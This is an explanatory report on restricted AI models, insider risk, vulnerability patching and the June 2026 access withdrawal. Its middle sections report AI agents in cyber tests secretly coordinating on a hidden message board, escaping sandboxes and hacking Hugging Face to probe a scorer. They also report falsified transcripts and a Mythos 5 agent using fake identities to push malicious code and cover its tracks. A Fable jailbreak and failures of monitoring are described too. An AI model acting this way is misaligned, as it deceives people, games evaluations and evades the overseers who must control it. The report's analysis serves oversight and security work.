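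In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that "sophisticated insiders" remain outside the scope of ASL-3, its security standard for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that defending against them would require more investment in security than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with intelligence services, and warn that even excellent vetting cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents.

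The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because weights are large, the speed limit delays copying enough to give a security team time to notice the transfer. A hypothetical one-terabyte model would take just over two hours to copy at 125 megabytes per second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. The limit is less useful against an employee who can change it, or against two employees working together.

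These protections also don't stop people from misusing a model through an ordinary login. A company could meet SL5 for its weights and still have a contractor who shares a password, as apparently happened with Mythos Preview. RAND's scale therefore helps assess the risk of theft and, to some extent, tampering, but it is little help in assessing the more common kinds of insider.

### Evidence a developer could provide

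Delaney and colleagues propose that developers regularly report to regulators on the risks of using their own models internally. A report on insiders would cover their means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, with evidence that each is limited.

An insider's means are their own skills plus whatever the internal model adds. A developer could test whether the model helps people with cyberattacks or weapons more than public models do, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests from staff. Such tests would probably show that the internal model gives staff an advantage in writing exploits. Mythos 5 was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to write a working Firefox exploit, so Anthropic could hardly have argued in June that its staff had no better model than the public did. It would have had to rely on evidence about motive and opportunity.

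To assess motive, Delaney and colleagues ask for a summary of background checks in high-risk roles, the number of people flagged as possible risks, and any breaches of security rules, including innocent ones. Innocent breaches matter because they show how easily someone could break the rules on purpose. None of this reveals what an employee intends, and a well-prepared spy might have a perfect record.

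Opportunity is the easiest factor to measure. The report would give the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, with separate figures for those who can use versions with fewer safeguards and those who can access the weights, including the weights of retired models that are still powerful. It would also describe how the company logs use and looks for unusual patterns, and give results from tests in which security experts play an insider backed by a foreign state.

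Some of this evidence might have exposed the weakness behind the Mythos Preview incident. A count of contractors would have shown how many people outside Anthropic could reach the model on launch day. A search for unusual patterns might have found several people using one contractor's access, although the forum members could have gone unnoticed if they used it lightly.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to update the report every three months, and within 14 days if a new model or an incident undermines its argument. They recommend putting the material on insiders in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a description of the controls to get around them. This is reasonable, but it prevents partners and the public from comparing companies.

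The proposal goes further than the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for their plans. The EU's code of practice mentions insider threats, but binds only companies that sign it. A developer could comply with all three and still omit much of the evidence about insiders.

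### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Delaney and colleagues apply the same three factors to AI models that cause harm without human instruction. In July 2026, two organisations discovered that agents in their own cybersecurity tests had caused such harm.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had removed the usual cyber safeguards and meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

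Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a separate investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to send over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

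Most of these agents had been set impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their methods too. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

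The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The early stages closely resembled an insider misusing ordinary permissions. OpenAI had given agents a shared login so that they could install software packages. In May, agents used that login, without exploiting any flaw, to leave each other notes in the package system. A technical report from OpenAI shows that the company then missed several chances to stop them:

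| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to the board, but they advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over the package system, and began repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | A new alert led to the discovery of the wider attack |

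Agents had a new message board running by 8 July, and the main intrusion into Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the incident to its own tests. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant.

OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Customers' agents were therefore better supervised in this respect than the company's own. Anthropic has argued that it can monitor internal use much better than third parties' use, but this case shows that a developer might not apply that monitoring during tests, when it deliberately removes safeguards.

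The independent investigation had limits. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts and did not pay them.

### Mythos 5 in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and, unlike OpenAI, had deliberately allowed internet access.

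In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

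| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the test in real time. The agents had never been told to avoid real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions.

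It is unclear whether the model was treating the people as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

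Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three of the company's own to a failure of operational security and two problems with the model: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In Anthropic's own incidents, a test environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet by mistake.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

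OpenAI's agents and Google's engineer were most alike in opportunity. Both started with access that their organisation had given them, and both went unnoticed partly because their early activity looked like work. Narrow permissions, separate logins and prompt investigation of alerts would help against either. Shared logins are particularly risky because nobody can tell who used them.

Ding and the agents had very different motives. He stood to gain a career and a company, while they were trying to pass a test. Background checks, salaries and the threat of prison have no effect on an agent. A developer can instead change the agent's training, remove impossible tasks or give it an acceptable way to stop. The developer can also read the agent's written reasoning, which no employer can do with its staff.

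That reasoning is imperfect evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but investigators normally treat such records as reliable.

Agents also differ from human insiders in number and speed. A spy who wanted 700 accomplices would have to recruit them one at a time, risking exposure with each. On 11 July, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours of learning of it, because they ran on the same few models and reacted in similar ways. A developer can, however, stop hundreds of agents at once and rerun them to find the cause, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

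The two threats could also combine. OpenAI found that agents did not always distrust goals that other agents passed on. A dishonest employee might exploit this by leaving instructions where agents would read them, and the logs would then show the agents carrying out the attack. No published case describes this, but investigators who find an agent misbehaving should check whether a person prompted it.

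### Why these cases cannot give rates

To estimate how often insiders misuse access, researchers would need to know how many incidents occurred, and how many people had access and for how long. Neither is public. Developers do not publish how many employees and contractors can use each model, and Lindner's figure of "thousands" at Anthropic's partners was an outsider's guess.

The number of incidents is uncertain because so many were discovered by chance. A journalist had a source in or near the Discord group, a supplier misdirected an email about Waymo's rival, and Google searched Ding's history after learning about a talk in Beijing. Companies also have reasons to handle a case privately, such as embarrassment or the cost of a trial.

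Finding no known cases would not be very reassuring either. Suppose 10,000 people have access for a year, each case of misuse has a 20% chance of becoming public, and none becomes public. If each person acts independently, the true number of cases could be as high as 15 at the usual 95% confidence level. If each case has only a 2% chance of becoming public, the number could be as high as 150.

A developer can use agents' records to count unsanctioned actions, but the resulting rates are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The true rate in that test would probably lie between 11% and 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

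*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first examined about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

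Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. Claude had little opportunity to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts, so the lower rate is a poor guide to the risk in a difficult hacking task with an open internet connection. AISI's 21% comes from a single task that was unusually likely to provoke an attack, so it is a poor guide to the rate in more typical situations.

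## Evidence on organisations without direct access

Lack of access to a restricted model such as Mythos could hurt an organisation through five mechanisms. The table rates the evidence for each mechanism as "strong" if it has occurred in real incidents, "moderate" if there is direct evidence for part of it, and "weak" if it is mostly a prediction.

| Mechanism | Best evidence | Main gap | Grade |
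|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation runs flawed software but cannot scan it with the best tool | Partners found many more flaws once they had Mythos Preview | Nobody has measured extra harm to those without it | Moderate |
| Published patches show attackers where the flaws were | Attackers hacked hundreds of websites that had not installed a fix | Attackers rarely reveal how they learned of a flaw | Strong |
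| Attackers turn to softer targets | Bug hunters moved away from partners' code | Nobody has seen attackers do the same | Weak |
| The organisation or its regulator cannot judge the threat at first hand | Eurozone banks still lacked the model a month after its launch, and few regulators collect data on AI | No known bad decision resulted | Moderate |
| The organisation depends on suppliers who have access | An attack on one supplier disrupted nearly 300 banks | Unequal access to AI played no known part | Strong for the dependence, weak for the role of access |

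### One flaw, from discovery to the hospital

Suppose an approved partner uses Mythos to find a serious flaw in the patient-records software that a hospital runs. The intervals in this fictional example come from real measurements.

| Day | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner reports the flaw to the vendor | |
| 14 | The vendor ships a patch | Two weeks to write it |
| 22 | An attacker who studied the patch has a working exploit | Eight days after the patch |
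| 57 | The hospital installs the patch | 43 days after the patch |

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. Tenable (2026), a security company, cites a median patching time of 43 days from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The eight-day figure is the least reliable because it comes from a single case.

A working exploit exists for 35 days before the hospital installs the patch. If the hospital took 21 days to install the patch instead of 43, that period would shrink to 13 days. Software companies usually wait about 45 days after releasing a patch before they publish the technical details of the flaw, which would be day 59 in this example. The delay is meant to protect users who update slowly, but it does little against an attacker who can work out the flaw from the patch.

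The patch may briefly make the hospital less safe. If no attacker knew about the flaw before day 14, the patch gave them their first clue. If attackers were already using the flaw, the hospital loses little from the publicity and benefits as soon as it installs the patch.

Access to Mythos would not help the hospital much here. The hospital cannot repair the vendor's code and may have no right to scan it. It could use the model to find which of its machines run the flawed version or to set up a temporary defence, but most of the delay comes from testing and installing the update.

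The eight-day interval comes from Ghost, open-source software for running blogs and newsletters. Claude found a flaw that let anyone on the internet read a site's database, and Ghost's developers released a fix in mid-February 2026. The security company SentinelOne saw attackers using the flaw by 27 February, according to CybelAngel's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026). Researchers at another company, Qianxin, began seeing hacked sites in early May and eventually counted more than 700, including some belonging to Harvard and Oxford, according to SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* (2026). The attackers added code to the sites' articles to trick visitors into running malware.

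The fix came out before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, so an earlier Claude model must have found the flaw. The case shows that attackers can exploit an AI-found flaw in sites that are slow to update, but they may have learned about it from security companies' public descriptions rather than from the patch.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

Two recent measures of attackers' speed seem to contradict each other. Google's researchers found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018. By 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the estimate was −7 days, meaning that attacks began an average of a week before the patch. But Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports a median of 80 days between the publication of a flaw and its appearance on the security company VulnCheck's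 list of exploited flaws, down from 120 days in 2025.

A few flaws that attackers secretly used for months before the patch can pull the average below zero, even if attackers first exploited most flaws after it. For example, if attackers first exploit five flaws at −100, −30, 5, 20 and 70 days from the patch, the average is −7 days but the median is 5 days. Google and VulnCheck also use different samples and count from different dates.

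VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. About 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, when no organisation could have installed a fix. About 200 (40%) reached the list within a month of publication. An organisation that always took 43 days to install fixes would therefore have been unprotected when attacks began on at least 40% of the flaws. These dates are for the first known attack on anyone, so a particular hospital may have had longer.

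Defenders were already patching more slowly before Mythos existed. The median time to patch in Verizon's report rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%, according to Information Security Buzz. The report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In that period, exploiting a flaw overtook using stolen logins as the most common way into a network. Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

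After the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the number of known flaws rose much faster than the number of exploited ones. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 8,539 new serious flaws in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, while newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40. Over six months, Garrity found 45% more published flaws than in the previous half-year, but only 10% more exploited ones. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

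These figures are early, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces months after a flaw becomes public and Garrity's data end less than three months after the launch. Still, known attacks had not multiplied by summer, although patches had, which counts against the most alarming forecasts for that period. A joint report by three security bodies had warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

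Cisco Talos (2026), a security research group, found that 46% of the flaws attackers were exploiting in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. It also found that 95% of the roughly 3,700 flaws with the highest severity scores had less than a 5% estimated chance of exploitation. A small organisation with no AI tools could therefore avoid much of its risk by fixing the flaws that attackers are known to use before those that only have high scores.

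### Have attackers moved to softer targets?

It is still only a prediction that attackers will shift towards organisations without access. Mosk found that independent bug hunters moved away from the code of companies with Mythos, but no published study has found attackers doing the same.

Some of the data could be mistaken for evidence of displacement. Systems for running websites, which many small organisations use, accounted for a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in the past. But security companies have been recording many more flaws in WordPress plugins since 2024, which makes attacks on small websites more visible. Nearly half of the hacked Ghost sites were personal blogs or independent sites, but the attackers also hacked Harvard and Oxford, so they seem to have chosen sites that had not updated, whatever their size.

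Attackers who find a partner's software harder to exploit may also keep the same victim and change their method. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* lists stolen logins, deception, insiders and suppliers among the cheaper alternatives to developing a new exploit. A criminal gang that could no longer break into a large bank's software might send the bank's employees more phishing emails instead, in which case a small bank would notice no difference.

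The slow change in attackers' methods also makes rapid displacement less likely. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, concluded that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 added to existing techniques rather than replacing them. To detect displacement, researchers would need to compare attacks on organisations that rely on partners' software with attacks on similar organisations that do not, before and after the partners fixed flaws in that software. The comparison would require records of victims, including small organisations that often do not report attacks.

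### Banks and their supervisors

Banking is the best-documented case of unequal access because bank executives discussed Mythos publicly and regulators asked about it. The first table entries come mainly from a Reuters report that Gulf Times carried in April and from S&P Global (2026) in May.

| Institution | Position in spring 2026 | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Access from the launch | Anthropic |
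| Bank of America | Testing since the start | An unnamed source |
| Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, BNY | Access by April | Their executives |
| Citigroup | Using it for internal tests | An unnamed source |
| Eurozone banks | No access as of 8 May | An unnamed source |
| UK banks | Access not yet arranged at the end of May | The governor of the Bank of England |

Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that everyone was trying to get access but that he thought limiting it for now was right. The Dutch bank ING and the Swiss bank UBS turned to suppliers that had the model. ING said it was working with members of Project Glasswing on immediate protections and reviewing the security of its software suppliers.

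Supervisors were slower to express alarm than some of their statements suggest. In April, three European supervisory sources told Reuters that they were not yet overly concerned and were using their existing checks on banks' cyber resilience. The European Central Bank (ECB) and other regulators asked banks whether they understood the threat and could respond. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that by late May the ECB was telling banks to fix flaws faster, while US regulators had set no formal expectations.

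The Association of German Banks said it was in "continuous dialogue" about Mythos with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, as well as the finance ministry and the financial supervisor BaFin. It also said that German banks were already well prepared.

In April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). At the end of May, he argued that banks are too closely connected for each country to handle the risk alone. Three authors at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that extreme losses from cyberattacks could cause funding problems, raise doubts about banks' solvency and disrupt wider markets. They wanted supervisors to treat AI-driven attacks as a threat to financial stability, not only as a technical matter.

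Neither Bailey nor the IMF authors needed to use Mythos to make these arguments, because they concern how an attack would spread between banks. First-hand testing matters more for judging how likely an attack is. Britain was better placed than the eurozone to judge this because its AI Security Institute had tested the model. In an open letter on 15 April, the government wrote that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the Institute had assessed before. A country can therefore understand the threat well even if its banks have no access to the model.

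The ECB's advice also suggests that first-hand access is not always necessary, because fixing flaws faster makes banks safer whether Mythos is as good as Anthropic claims or only half as good. Access would be more useful for a costly decision with a less obvious answer, such as whether to replace an old payment system years ahead of schedule. No published case shows a bank or supervisor getting such a decision wrong because it lacked the model.

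More of the financial sector has since gained access. Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial industry, joined Project Glasswing when the programme expanded in June. The expansion also added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, but Anthropic did not name the new members, so it is unclear whether they included any European banks. Since October, banks with a paid Claude account have also been able to apply for Defense Access.

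### What surveys have measured

The largest survey covered the financial sector in 151 countries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published it in April 2026, with help from the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and other bodies. The sample included 350 financial institutions, more than 140 AI vendors and 130 central banks and financial authorities, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

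Financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. Only about two in ten authorities reported advanced adoption. 24% collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Among all respondents, 69% relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models, and just over a third used Anthropic's.

The researchers collected the answers between October 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, although news coverage linked the results to it. The survey measured the use of ordinary AI and the collection of data, not who could use restricted models or how quickly anyone could repair a flaw. It is good evidence that many regulators lack the data to see how AI is changing their industry, but only indirect evidence that they would misjudge an attack.

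A healthcare survey gives more direct evidence of readiness. In March 2026, RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software, surveyed 551 people involved in buying medical devices, according to TechTarget (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* reports that 44% said their organisations used devices with known, unpatched flaws, and 28% said they used devices that the manufacturer no longer supported. But 82% said they had deployed or were testing protection that tries to block exploits while software runs, the kind of product RunSafe sells.

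The 44% could be too low, because respondents may not know the state of every device, and buyers who knew of no unpatched flaws may not have looked for them. But RunSafe benefits commercially from high figures, and an online panel may not represent all hospitals.

For *Patching Up*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues instead interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device manufacturers about how updates reach connected medical devices. Interviews can uncover the reasons for a delay, such as a dispute over who should install an update, but 12 organisations are too few to show how common each reason is.

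None of these studies asked organisations whether they had applied for a restricted model, whether the provider had refused them, and how often attackers had since broken in. Without those answers, researchers cannot separate the effect of lacking access from that of being small or short of staff, because organisations that lack access are often also small and short of staff.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

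Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is the best evidence that organisations without the strongest tool miss flaws. But Mozilla had also built a system around the model to run tests, discard duplicates and check patches, so the stronger model may not explain the whole increase.

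Companies such as Mozilla employ people who can fix the flaws the model finds, but open-source software often depends on a few volunteers, known as maintainers. Much of the software that small organisations use contains these volunteers' code. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that Claude has found in open-source projects. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved the dashboard's May figures, so they can be compared with November's.

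| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. On average, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number patched by about 23. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

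The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong. Anthropic also found that it had counted many flaws twice. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that removing duplicates in November lowered the total number of reports from the month before.

However, Anthropic has confirmed many more flaws than it has been able to report. Six outside security firms check the findings by hand and had reviewed 6,376 by November. They judged 94% of these to be real, including flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

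Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a large number of poor reports written by AI. At launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. This funding was poorly matched to the work, because credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to review it.

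Some researchers doubt the figures themselves. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's answer is a public ledger containing, for each finding, a code computed from the full details. When Anthropic later reveals those details, anyone can recompute the code and check that nothing has changed. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether a flaw was real or serious.

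Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger about five months into the project and found that it showed 202 patched flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Claude also seemed to overstate how serious the flaws were. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some flaws had been fixed by the time Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's record of one finding in Ghost, *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026), gives 18 February as the date of the patch and 8 May as the date Anthropic sent its report.

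These problems cast more doubt on the headline numbers than on the claim that repair is too slow. If only half of the 4,458 flaws without a known patch were real and serious, maintainers would still have more than 2,000 to fix.

### The November 2026 outages

Patching too fast can also harm organisations. In November 2026, technology failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA). Routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions appeared to be responsible (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The US government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

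*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) links outages to AI more directly, reporting that banks and the NSA attributed them to hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials similarly warned about the danger of fixing flaws under pressure. Hurried patching is therefore a plausible cause of some of the outages, but not of all of them. Microsoft, for example, said that its outage did not stem from AI.

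JPMorgan had used Mythos since April. If a rushed fix did cause its problems, access to the model did not prevent the rush and may have added to it by revealing more flaws to fix.

How quickly an organisation should install a patch depends on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. Suppose that skipping two weeks of tests adds a 1% chance of an outage costing $1 million, an expected cost of $10,000. If the organisation waits, an attacker might use the flaw to do $5 million of damage. For a typical flaw with a 0.1% chance of attack in those two weeks, the expected cost of waiting is $5,000, so the organisation should run the tests. For a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, the chance might be 2% and the expected cost $100,000, so it should install the patch immediately. An order to patch everything faster could therefore do more harm than good, although these figures are hypothetical.

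### Does access matter less than repair?

Anthropic argues that Glasswing also protects organisations outside it, because so many of them install the partners' updates. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing. Defenders who cannot direct the restricted model also get some of the benefit through output-only products such as Claude Security.

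This argument works best for a customer with current software and automatic updates. A hospital that tests each update by hand may gain less. If its staff can test 40 updates a month and its suppliers go from releasing 30 a month to 60, its backlog grows by 20 updates every month. Partners' fixes also don't reach devices that the manufacturer has stopped supporting. More than a quarter of respondents in the RunSafe survey said they used such devices.

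The economics of repair also suggest that more access would achieve less than it seems. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* works out the cost of an accepted fix by adding up the whole process:

cost per accepted fix = (finding + checking + preparing the fix + review and release) / number of genuine flaws

Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible flaws at a cost of $20 each, and 900 are genuine. People spend two hours checking each report and ten hours preparing, reviewing and releasing each fix, at $100 an hour. The total is $1.12 million, or about $1,244 per fix. A free model would save only about $22 per fix, while cutting the ten hours to five would save $500.

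The example leaves out flaws that a weaker model would never find, and finding those flaws is the main reason to want the stronger one. A stronger model might also save time by writing better patches and clearer reports. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches.

The best real-world comparison also suggests that repair capacity matters. In the first three weeks after Claude Security launched, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Open-source maintainers, who were receiving reports of flaws found by the stronger Mythos Preview, had patched 97 by 22 May. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code with their own staff. The two groups had different kinds of flaws, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of staffing. It does show that defenders with engineers can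 achieve a lot with a weaker model.

Small organisations may have neither the engineers nor the model. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who work on financial services for the poor, says it is unclear whether Glasswing's protections will reach small lenders and mobile money operators in developing countries. Their dependence on suppliers is already a proven risk. In July 2024, a ransomware attack on one technology provider disrupted payments at nearly 300 small Indian banks, leaving customers unable to withdraw cash. Better tools and enough staff at the provider might have protected all of these banks, whereas giving each bank its own access to an AI model would have done little about a flaw in the provider's systems.

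Some organisations do not respond even when someone else tells them that attackers have broken in. Qianxin contacted many owners of the hacked Ghost sites, and the vast majority never replied.

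## What happened when access was withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because of a US government order. Ordinary customers and vetted defenders lost access on the same evening, but some waited much longer than others to get it back. This makes the episode a rough natural experiment in what each group loses when access ends.

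### From the order to the restoration

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for all users |
| 26 June | The department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
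| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it also shut out US citizens, whom the order did not bar. It had very little time to find another solution. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the department set a 90-minute deadline before imposing the controls. The formal letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time, and both models were offline by 10pm.

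The Commerce Department had never before treated the use of a hosted AI model as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without ever receiving the weights or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions in which the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

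The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not count potential access alone as a release of technology. If the department's reading is correct, the department could use the same power against any US company that offers AI to foreigners.

Access came back unevenly. The 26 June letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to the rest of Project Glasswing, including its foreign members. Fable was also slightly more restrictive than before, because a classifier Anthropic had added blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

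### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter did not explain the security concern, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the government's case. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Tom's Hardware reported that he also said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

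A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a threat. The two accounts are partly compatible, since there could have been hours of tense calls on 12 June and no warning before that day.

Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

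If those tests are right, attackers could still get the results in Amazon's report after Fable was withdrawn, by downloading Kimi. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own product, and matching those results does not show how much further someone could have taken the jailbreak. Officials also had independent grounds for doubt, because four days before Anthropic's announcement the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team had reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable, according to The Stack.

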